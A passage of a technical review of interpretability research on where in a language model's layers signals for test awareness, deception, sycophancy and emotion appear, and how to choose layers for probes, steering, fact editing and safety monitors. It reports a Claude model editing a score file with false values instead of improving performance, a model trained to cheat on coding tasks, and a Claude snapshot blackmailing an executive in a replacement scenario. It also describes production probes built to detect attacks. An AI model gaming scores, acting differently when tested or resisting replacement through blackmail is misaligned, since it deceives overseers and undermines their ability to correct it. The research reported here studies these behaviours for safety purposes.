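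In other audits, the relevant words appeared in the lens but never in the output. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without comment while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Claude Opus 4.6, asked to improve a system's performance, edited the score file instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

The same word can have several causes. "Fake" appeared when a scenario was staged, when search results were false, and when Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug. "Fictional" also ranked high when Sonnet 4.5 was asked to play one of 40 characters. Even a sign of deceptive intent can be hard to interpret. One model was trained on documents about cheating in coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. It showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. Much of that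 signal was already there after training on the documents alone, so some of it may reflect their topic.

The researchers also built a score for test awareness in Opus 4.6 from the words "fictional" and "simulation", measured against 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the score on all 11 sets, significantly on eight. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored above ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The score averages over layers from 38% to 92% of the model's depth, so it doesn't show where in that range the signal emerges.

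### Comparing the depths

| What the labels describe | Model | Depth where it is most readable |
|---|---|---|
| The model can recall a fact | Gemma 2 2B | Levels off at about 19% |
| An instruction to deceive | Llama 3.1 8B | 34% to 63% |
| An instruction to deceive | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% or 28% |
| Agreement with a false claim | Llama 3.1 8B | 59% |
| A test-like prompt | Five of six models | Middle to end |
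| A test-like prompt | Nemotron3-49B | First few layers |

The two depths for Llama 3.3 70B come from the same probe design. Von Klinski and colleagues found that validating on data from the probe's own training set led to layer 4, while validating on a separate set of deceptive role-plays led to layer 22. An instruction may be easy to detect at layer 4, but the feature that carries over to new lies is easier to read at layer 22.

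Bajwa and Poesio provide the best comparison within one model, using the same procedure for the deception and sycophancy rows on Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that sycophancy peaks later because the model must combine the reply's stance with the truth of the user's claim, whereas the deception pairs contrast only two instructions. That is plausible, but it would mean that the earlier peak for deception reflects only the difference between those instructions.

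The labels for test awareness are the least certain, because they describe where a prompt came from or how it is framed. A model may treat a realistic test as ordinary use, or an odd request from a real user as a test. Unless the labels reflect how the model itself classifies each prompt, a peak at any layer could just mark where the style of test prompts is easiest to detect. The labels for truth are the most certain, since anyone can check which country Bishkek is in, but finding the layer where truth emerges still requires training data in which the true answer is sometimes unlikely or goes against the instructions.

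## Where emotional content emerges

A study can label the emotion a text names, the emotion a reader would infer, or the emotion that shapes the model's reply. These can differ for the same message. "My dog passed away this morning" names no emotion, but a reader would infer that the writer is sad, and a good reply would be warm rather than sad. "I'm not angry" names an emotion that the writer denies, and an assistant may answer a furious customer calmly. Probes trained on different kinds of label may find emotion at different layers.

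The research described here shows what researchers can read from a model's hidden states and how altering those states changes the output, but none of it shows that a model feels anything.

### Probes for the emotion of a text

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used descriptions of events, each labelled by its writer with one of 13 emotions to show how they had felt. The prompt asked the model to name the emotion as its next word, and linear probes predicted the emotion from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy rose until layer 10 of 16, or 63% of the depth, and then hardly changed. In the other nine models, it also levelled off around the middle layers.

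Activation patching gave similar depths. The researchers copied the last token's states from a run on a description of one emotion into a run on a description of another, five neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the first emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying early hidden states had no effect, while copying them from about layer 10 onward usually transferred the emotion. Copying only the attention outputs worked around layers 9 to 11, and copying only the MLP outputs worked slightly later. Layer 9 was the first layer where the last token attended mainly to emotionally important words. So attention seems to collect the relevant information in these layers, and the MLPs then process it. In a control task with similar syntax but a different question, the final layers mattered most.

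However, Tak and colleagues analysed only the descriptions where the model's answer matched the writer's label, so the correct label was always the word the model was about to output. Layer 10 may be where that answer settles at the last position, and the model may have represented the writer's emotion earlier, at the words of the description.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, compared five depths in two chat models. They used about 400,000 Reddit-style texts with seven labels (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral), so guessing is right 14.3% of the time. Their probes read the last token of the chat template:

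| Depth | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (embedding) | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Llama's curve is flat from the middle onward, with its last three scores within a point of each other, while Qwen's is still rising at 50% depth. Five depths are too few to locate a peak more precisely. The labels are also not fully independent, because another Qwen model assigned them after rewriting or inventing about 40% of the texts to express a chosen emotion. Such texts may show the emotion more clearly in their vocabulary than ordinary messages do. The probes also had a hidden layer, so they could combine cues in ways a linear probe could not.

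### What the words already give away

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from vocabulary. They also used the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, but they averaged the states over each text. Their 4,000 texts were short descriptions of situations, written by people and labelled with one of ten emotions. They held out a fifth of the texts for testing:

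| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the averaged embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The words alone account for about five sixths of the improvement over guessing, and the model's layers add nine points of accuracy. Accuracy rose from the embedding, stayed roughly level from layer 8 to layer 17 (29% to 61% of the depth), and fell towards the end. Layer 11 did best in cross-validation on the training texts, but with only 800 test texts the standard error is 1.7 points, so the plateau is more certain than the exact location of the peak.

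This probe scored 54.5% on the embeddings, while Zhang and Zhong's scored at chance on the same architecture because it read a template token that is the same in every prompt. A claim that emotion "emerges" after layer 0 may therefore describe only when the information reaches the token being probed.

The probe's nine-point advantage over word counts also varies between emotions. The probe told "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for word counts. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probe reached 60.3% and word counts 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The hidden states gave no advantage on that pair, perhaps because people use the two labels for much the same situations.

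High accuracy in an early layer can also come from cues unrelated to emotion. In Shou and Guan's work on jealousy, some directions were very accurate in the first few layers but did poorly when applied to later ones. They suspect these directions picked up superficial cues such as sentence length. The failure to transfer doesn't prove this, because later layers could represent the same property along a different direction. But accuracy in the early layers also varied sharply between adjacent layers, and steering there had erratic effects. From the middle layers onward, accuracy settled near 100% and steering became more reliable.

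In the later layers, a text's score for jealousy was close to a weighted sum of its scores for how much better the rival does and how much the activity matters to the narrator. The activity's importance gained weight relative to the rival's advantage as depth increased. The weight of the day of the week, included as a placebo, stayed near zero. This suggests that the directions in later layers reflect the meaning of the situation, although the prompts used to extract them asked for an explicit rating of each factor.

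### Building 171 emotion vectors

The most detailed study of emotion across layers is Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They worked at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and instead of training a classifier they built one vector per emotion at each layer:

1. List 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. Have Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, which gives 205,200 stories. In each one, a character experiences the emotion.
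3. Run the stories through the model and average the states in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. Average these over all the stories for an emotion, and subtract the average over all emotions.
5. Remove directions that vary in emotionally neutral text.

If v(e) is the vector after step 4, the last step gives

v′(e) = v(e) − Σ (v(e)·p_k) p_k

where the p_k are the main directions of variation in a set of neutral transcripts, as many as are needed to cover half the variance there. The projection of a new state on v′(e) measures how strongly the vector for emotion e is active. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

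The researchers first tested the vectors on 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone who has just received an eviction notice. The matching vector was strongly active just before the reply. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, which suggests these measurements at least partly reflect the caring reply Claude was about to give.

### From local wording to context

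Sofroniew and colleagues then changed one detail of a prompt at a time and followed the effect through the layers and token positions.

One prompt, similar to the Tylenol message in the J-lens tests, had two versions. In both, a user reports feeling great and asks for help getting more, but in one the user has taken a standard dose and in the other an overdose. In the early layers, there was no clear difference between the versions in how active the "terrified" vector was. In later layers, it was more active for the overdose, even on the user's cheerful words. The user says they feel good and probably does, so the vector must reflect something else, such as the danger of the situation. The difference was largest at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

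The layer at which negation changed the activity depended on the token, so a claim about the layer where negation is resolved has to specify the token. At the emotion word itself, early-layer activity was similar whether the sentence said someone was feeling the emotion or not feeling it, but by the late layers, activity for the negated version had dropped to near zero. At the end of the sentence, the two versions already differed in the early layers. At the colon after "Assistant", they differed only in later layers.

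Another prompt has two versions, which differ only in whether a ten-year marriage has been really hard or really good lately. Both then describe an anniversary party in the same cheerful words. In the early layers, the two versions differed most at "hard" and "good", and barely at all during the description of the party. The late layers kept some of the difference throughout the description, and at the Assistant colon the "happy" vector was much more active in the version with the good marriage.

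The last set contained 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and the text mentions both people again later. At the emotion words, the matching vectors were active from the early layers onward. At a later "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weakly active in the early layers and more active in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model therefore seems to retrieve the right emotion when the text mentions a person again.

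Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from these examples that early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of the local wording, while later layers represent the emotion relevant to the next words. The pattern holds across four kinds of prompt, which is good evidence for the claim about later layers but weaker evidence that early layers lack contextual emotion. In early layers, vectors made by averaging over whole stories mostly pick up vocabulary, so they could miss contextual emotion that those layers represent along other directions. Training a separate probe at each layer on pairs such as the two doses would test this.

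### The emotion of the reply

To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ, such as a complaint that Claude's last answer was useless. They measured the vectors at the punctuation ending the user's message, at the colon after "Assistant", and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Values at the colon correlated with those in the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for values at the end of the user's message. So the emotional tone of the reply is largely set before the model generates the first token.

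Part of the 0.87 correlation may come from a tone common to all replies. The "loving" vector was more active at the colon than in the user's message for every prompt, so a generic caring tone could raise the correlation without reflecting the particular message. Computing the correlation separately for each emotion would show how much of it is specific to the prompt, but this would require more than eight prompts.

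The model also represents the other speaker's emotion, but along different directions. In dialogues where the two speakers had randomly chosen emotions, the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. They were almost perpendicular to the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results, so these directions aren't specific to the assistant.

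Smaller models also tend to reply in a different tone from the user's. In Zhang and Zhong's tests, another model judged only 18% of Qwen3 4B's replies to angry messages to be angry, but 81% of its replies to joyful messages to be joyful. Bollepally and colleagues compared the layer-11 states of messages and replies with the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. It fell most for "furious" and "angry" and rose slightly for "grateful". The model had instructions to act as a medical assistant, which probably made its replies calmer.

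Steering shows that Claude's emotion vectors affect its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at an activity's words, across a range of middle layers, raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size and sign of the effect closely followed how strongly, and in which direction, each vector had predicted the model's preferences before steering (r = 0.85), a pattern that general disruption of the model would not produce.

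In one version of the blackmail scenario, an assistant learns that a new system will replace it. An earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs; the final version wasn't used because it recognised the test too often. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate and subtracting it lowered the rate, while the "calm" vector had the opposite effects. Strongly subtracting "calm" often made the model email the whole company about the executive's affair instead, which doesn't count as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour.

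### The search for a lasting emotional state

The vectors follow the emotion relevant at each token, so they may be silent while a sad character discusses the weather. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a different representation that would encode a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not it was relevant. They generated dialogues in which an introduction describes a character's emotion, and trained a single probe on the character's turns to identify it from 15 options:

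| What the character does | Accuracy (chance 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

These scores are far above chance, but the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, which the test dialogues shared. When they ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, its values were very low, and the passages with the highest values had little emotional content.

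The negative result applies only to a representation that a linear probe can read at every token. As the researchers point out, a model doesn't need one, because it can leave the information at the tokens where the emotion came up and use attention to retrieve it later, as it seems to do when a text mentions a person again. The model could also represent the emotional state nonlinearly.

Zhang and Zhong report that a user's emotion remains detectable for hundreds of tokens into the reply, longest for anger and fear and more briefly for joy and surprise. This is compatible with the result from Claude, because the reply contains clues to the user's emotion. A probe can detect the user's fear from several sentences of reassurance, even if no state has persisted since the user's message. A classifier given only the words of the reply would show how much of the signal comes from them.

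### Circuits for expressing an emotion

The components that produce an emotional reply may differ from the ones that recognise emotion in a text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Do LLMs "Feel"?*, 2025) looked for the first kind in the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotion words and instructed the model to reply to each one in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. In a plot of the states at the last input token, the six emotions began to form separate clusters at layer 9 of 28. By layer 12, anger was close to disgust and sadness was close to fear.

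Averaging over the events and subtracting what the six emotions had in common gave a direction for each emotion at each layer. These directions were already perfectly separable at the first layer. However, the six prompts differed only in the emotion word in the instruction, which attention could have copied to the last token in that layer. The first-layer separation therefore probably reflects the named emotion, not one the model inferred from the event.

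Wang and colleagues next ranked the MLP neurons in each layer by how much they push the state along an emotion's direction, and ranked the attention heads by how much removing each one reduced that push. Removing the top two to four neurons in every layer caused most of the fall in the emotion score, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. The score measures the same directions that they used to choose the neurons, so this result is less informative than it seems.

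Their generation test is more convincing. For each emotion, they assembled a *circuit* of about 560 neurons and heads across all the layers, with more in the layers that most affected the final state. They then removed the instruction, raised the activity of these components by the amounts seen in the instructed runs, and let the model reply to new events. GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of the replies had the intended emotion, compared with 91.22% when they instead added the emotion directions to layers 11 to 20. The difference was largest for "surprise", where the directions achieved 67.71% and the circuit achieved 100%.

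The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but nearly half of their heads on average, which suggests that the heads are less specific to one emotion. The circuits could be transmitting the equivalent of "reply in anger", since their settings came from runs with that instruction. The model replied angrily even to 98.75% of the events with good outcomes. The test therefore shows that the circuits can control the emotion expressed in a reply, but it provides little evidence about how the model would choose that emotion from context.

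The simpler steering method also failed for some emotions in Qwen2.5 7B. It succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model harder to steer toward negative emotions, but they did not test a version without that training.

### Emotion geometry in other models

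In Claude, the arrangement of the 171 vectors resembles the way people judge emotions. The direction along which the vectors vary most correlates with human ratings of *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) at 0.81, and the second correlates with ratings of *arousal* (how intense it is) at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the similarities between the vectors at 14 central layers and found them fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. They don't find this stability surprising, since even simple word embeddings might give a similar arrangement. The vectors for "terrified" and "calm" can keep the same relation to each other at every layer while the inputs that activate them change, as in the Tylenol example.

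*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) is the closest replication. It repeats the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correlation with valence was 0.72. The correlation with arousal reached 0.67, but only with the full set of emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. Because this is a base model, the geometry can't depend on training as an assistant. However, the result describes only how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes about it.

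Hollowell also measured the geometry in all 46 layers and in the token embeddings. The geometry changed until layers 22 to 26 (48% to 57% of the depth), then stayed almost constant from layer 27 to layer 34. Much of it was already present in the token embeddings, where the correlation was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. The middle layers therefore strengthen a valence geometry that exists in the embeddings, whereas arousal depends much more on processing in the layers.

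*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) built emotion directions from sentences rewritten to express different emotions and tested them on eight human-written datasets in several languages. The directions for each emotion were similar across datasets, with average cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 in models from three families. Linear probes in the space defined by these directions identified only 39% to 47% of the emotions on average. The datasets seem to share emotion directions, but these directions leave out much of what distinguishes emotions in ordinary text.

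A less rigorous project, *Gemotions*, used a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B. The main direction separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions at all 11 layers tested, from 8% to 92% of the model's depth. The steering results are weak. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. With 100 runs per condition, the nine-point difference between adding and subtracting "calm" is less than two standard errors, and the high rate without steering leaves little room for an increase.

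van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found opposite depth profiles in two chat models. In Apertus 8B, which has 32 layers, the main direction had almost no correlation with valence until about layer 17, then exceeded 0.60 at layer 21. In the 42-layer Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 16 with one set of stories and fell to nearly zero by layer 18. Correlations with arousal were also at least twice as high with stories written by Gemma as with those written by Apertus. The study used only nine stories per emotion, so its vectors are much noisier than Claude's.

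The sudden fall in Gemma could happen even if the later layers still represent valence. Suppose the emotion vectors have a variance of 4 along a valence direction and 3 along an unrelated one, so the main direction is valence and the correlation is 1. If the next layers raise the other variance to 5 and leave valence alone, the main direction becomes the unrelated one and the correlation drops to 0. The CKA between the two layers is still 0.97. In Gemma, the CKA between any two layers was at least 0.73, and van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the model preserved the valence information. Fitting a direction to the human ratings at each layer, and testing it on emotions left out of the fit, would measure valence even where it isn't the largest source of variation.

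## Choosing a layer to monitor or to steer

Suppose the developers of a chat assistant want to flag requests for help with cyberattacks by training a probe, make the assistant less sycophantic by adding a direction to its hidden states, and correct an outdated fact by changing some weights. Each task may need a different layer, and the layer with the highest probe accuracy isn't necessarily right for any of them.

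Monitoring requires a layer where the signal can still be read on inputs unlike the training texts. Steering requires a layer early enough for later layers to act on the change. Editing requires changing weights that control the model's answer, which may not be the weights that normally supply it.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The strongest evidence that locating information in a model is different from controlling it comes from work on editing facts. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. In the 28-layer GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on an average over many facts. But tracing places many individual facts in other layers, such as 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better at the layers where a fact has a strong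 tracing effect.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to replace each true answer with a false one, at nine different layers, and computed

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 1% to 90% scores 0.89/0.99, or 0.90. They then used linear regression to see what predicts the score:

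| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

This result is partly due to ROME working at almost every layer tested. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The 94.7% of variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes mostly from failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

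This ceiling can't fully explain why tracing added so little. The study also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the same fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case where the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the full model, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made.

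Tracing can still narrow the search. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring the edits directly.

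Researchers choosing a layer to edit should apply the same edit at several layers to a set of validation facts. For each layer, they should score whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is paraphrased, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. The last two scores matter most when nearly every layer succeeds on the original wording. The final test should use other kinds of fact, such as people's employers if the validation facts were about the locations of buildings.

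### Monitors for Gemini and Claude

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that the company has deployed. All their probes read a single layer from the middle of the model and differ in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Here are the results for three probes trained only on shorter inputs:

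| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights over the whole input | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The long ordinary inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A plain average over that many tokens dilutes a short attack almost completely, while the best ten-token window still shows its full effect. All three probes used the same layer, so searching for a better layer would have missed the main problem, which was the averaging.

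Training the second probe on long inputs cut its miss rate on them to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. The window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such conversations.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a layer by joining the states from every layer into one long vector and training a linear probe on it. About 1.4% of a set of attempts to get dangerous information from Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded against this probe, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. These tests used at most 20,000 tokens of context, so they don't show whether combining layers would help with inputs as long as Gemini's. Kramár and colleagues did not test an all-layer probe.

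Reading every layer with a linear probe adds little computation, because the model has already computed the states and the probe needs only about two operations for each number it reads. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, where an all-layer probe needs 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

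Both teams got better results by pairing a probe with a separate classifier. In the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the outputs of both. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about 40 times less compute than an earlier system that ran a separate classifier on every exchange, though some of this saving came from a more efficient classifier. For Gemini, sending only the uncertain cases to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything and gave a lower error, though the error bars were wide.

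The Gemini study is also a good model for dividing the data. Kramár and colleagues used ordinary prompts unrelated to coding for validation and only coding prompts for the test. To choose a layer in the same way:

1. Train a probe at every few layers, plus one on all layers together.
2. Set each probe's threshold on harmless validation texts, so that all the probes have the same acceptable rate of false alarms.
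3. Compare how many harmful texts they miss, using validation texts that differ from the training texts in length, source or format.
4. Test only the chosen probe, on a third kind of text.

### Sweeping layers and strengths

For steering, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the best layer for probing with the best layer for steering. They used three models that accept text, audio and images, and changed the hidden states by

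h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where v is an emotion direction of length 1. An α of 0.12 therefore adds a vector 12% as long as the state, at any depth. In Qwen2.5-Omni they tested all 28 layers at two strengths, and a separate classifier rated the emotion of the generated text. The best layers, counting from 0, were:

| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 (100%) | 20 (74%) |
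| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) |

In Qwen, adding the joy direction at layer 27 raised the joy rating by 0.02, the same as a random direction. Adding it at layer 18 raised the rating by 0.15, and spreading it over layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised it by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares steering at those four layers with steering at layer 27 alone. Moving a single-layer intervention from layer 27 to layer 18 gives about a sevenfold gap, but that estimate is imprecise because the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

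Layer 27 is also Qwen's last layer, so no later layer could act on the change. The other two models are better evidence because several layers followed their best probing layers. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an "architectural invariant", but that term is too strong for a range that covers a quarter of the depth in three models.

Steering at four layers raised Qwen's perplexity on ordinary text by 49%, from 5.62 to 8.39, while a fluency rating by another model hardly changed. These figures don't show which single layer best balances effect and fluency.

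In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) steered five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models. They tested 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 settings per behaviour. For open-ended replies, they kept a setting only if more than 28 of 32 validation replies were reasonably fluent. They then chose the layer and strength using validation prompts and reported the score on separate test prompts.

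They also tested whether a cheap measure of readability could shorten the search:

d′ = distance between the two class averages along the steering direction / typical standard deviation within a class

If the averages are 6 apart and the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 3. When the steering vectors came from averages over whole replies, trying only a shortlist of the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 100% of the best layer's improvement. With vectors from the last token of each reply, the median was 90%, but some results were much worse. For example, the score for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Qwen3.5 9B was 0.44 without steering, 0.60 with the shortlist and 0.93 at the best layer overall.

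This conflicts less with the emotion study than it seems to. Hundia and colleagues measured how much of the improvement they recovered, not whether they found the best layer. If several layers steer about equally well, they could miss the best one and still recover most of the improvement. They also left out the first ten layers and measured readability along the steering direction. Readability is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist layers, as long as the researcher then tries steering at those layers and a few others.

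The sweep has to vary steering strength as well as layer. When *CLaS-Bench* (2026) steered the language of a model's output, low strengths were enough in early layers, where high strengths badly damaged coherence. Later layers needed higher strengths, which did not badly damage coherence there. A sweep at a single strength would therefore favour the layers suited to that strength.

Steering at a single layer may also not be enough. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a layer chosen for its probe accuracy, and the effect disappeared within a few layers. When it steered over a range of layers, the effect reached the output.

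A sweep should include a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector at each setting, to separate the effect of the concept from general disruption. The validation prompts should resemble the intended use. For instance, if the steering vector comes from multiple-choice questions but will be used on free-form replies, the researcher should choose the layer by testing on free-form replies.

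### Moving to another model

A probe or steering vector trained on one model won't normally work on another, because the directions in their hidden states don't correspond. But the depth that works best may carry over approximately. The 60% rule from Odonnat and colleagues is a reasonable first guess for a probe. In a 32-layer model, it suggests layer 19 (60% of 32 is 19.2), while their own formula counts from 0 and gives layer 18. Testing layers 16 to 22, or 50% to 69% of the depth, covers both.

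Testing only those seven layers could never show that the guess was wrong, so the researcher should add a few layers well outside the range, such as 8, 12, 26 and 30. Suppose the probe is a monitor, each layer's threshold allows 1% false alarms, and there are 500 harmful validation messages. These are two invented outcomes, as the percentage of harmful messages caught:

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
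|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 58 | 71 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Outcome B | 74 | 88 | 80 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 70 | 66 |

Outcome A supports the guess. The differences between layers 16 and 22 are small, so any layer near the middle of that range will do.

We reject it under outcome B because layer 12 catches 8 points more than layer 16, the best layer in the range. If layer 12 catches 60 messages that layer 16 misses, and layer 16 catches 20 that layer 12 misses, the standard error of the difference is √80/500, or 1.8 points, so the gap is too large to be noise. The next step is to test layers 9 to 15 and confirm the best one on new messages. Even without layer 12, the rise in scores towards the edge of the range would have been a warning that a better layer might lie outside it.

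For steering, testing the same seven layers at five strengths takes 35 settings, compared with 160 for the whole model. The guess is wrong if a layer outside the range has a clearly larger effect at the same level of fluency. If no layer inside the range works, the depth may not be the problem, and it is worth trying other strengths and rebuilding the direction before abandoning the range. When Wang and colleagues applied their four-layer method to other models at the same relative depths, it raised the joy rating by 0.42 in Phi-4 but only 0.02 in MiniCPM, where the confidence interval included zero. Yet the layers they used in MiniCPM (14, 18, 22 and 27) were on either side of its best single layer, 19.
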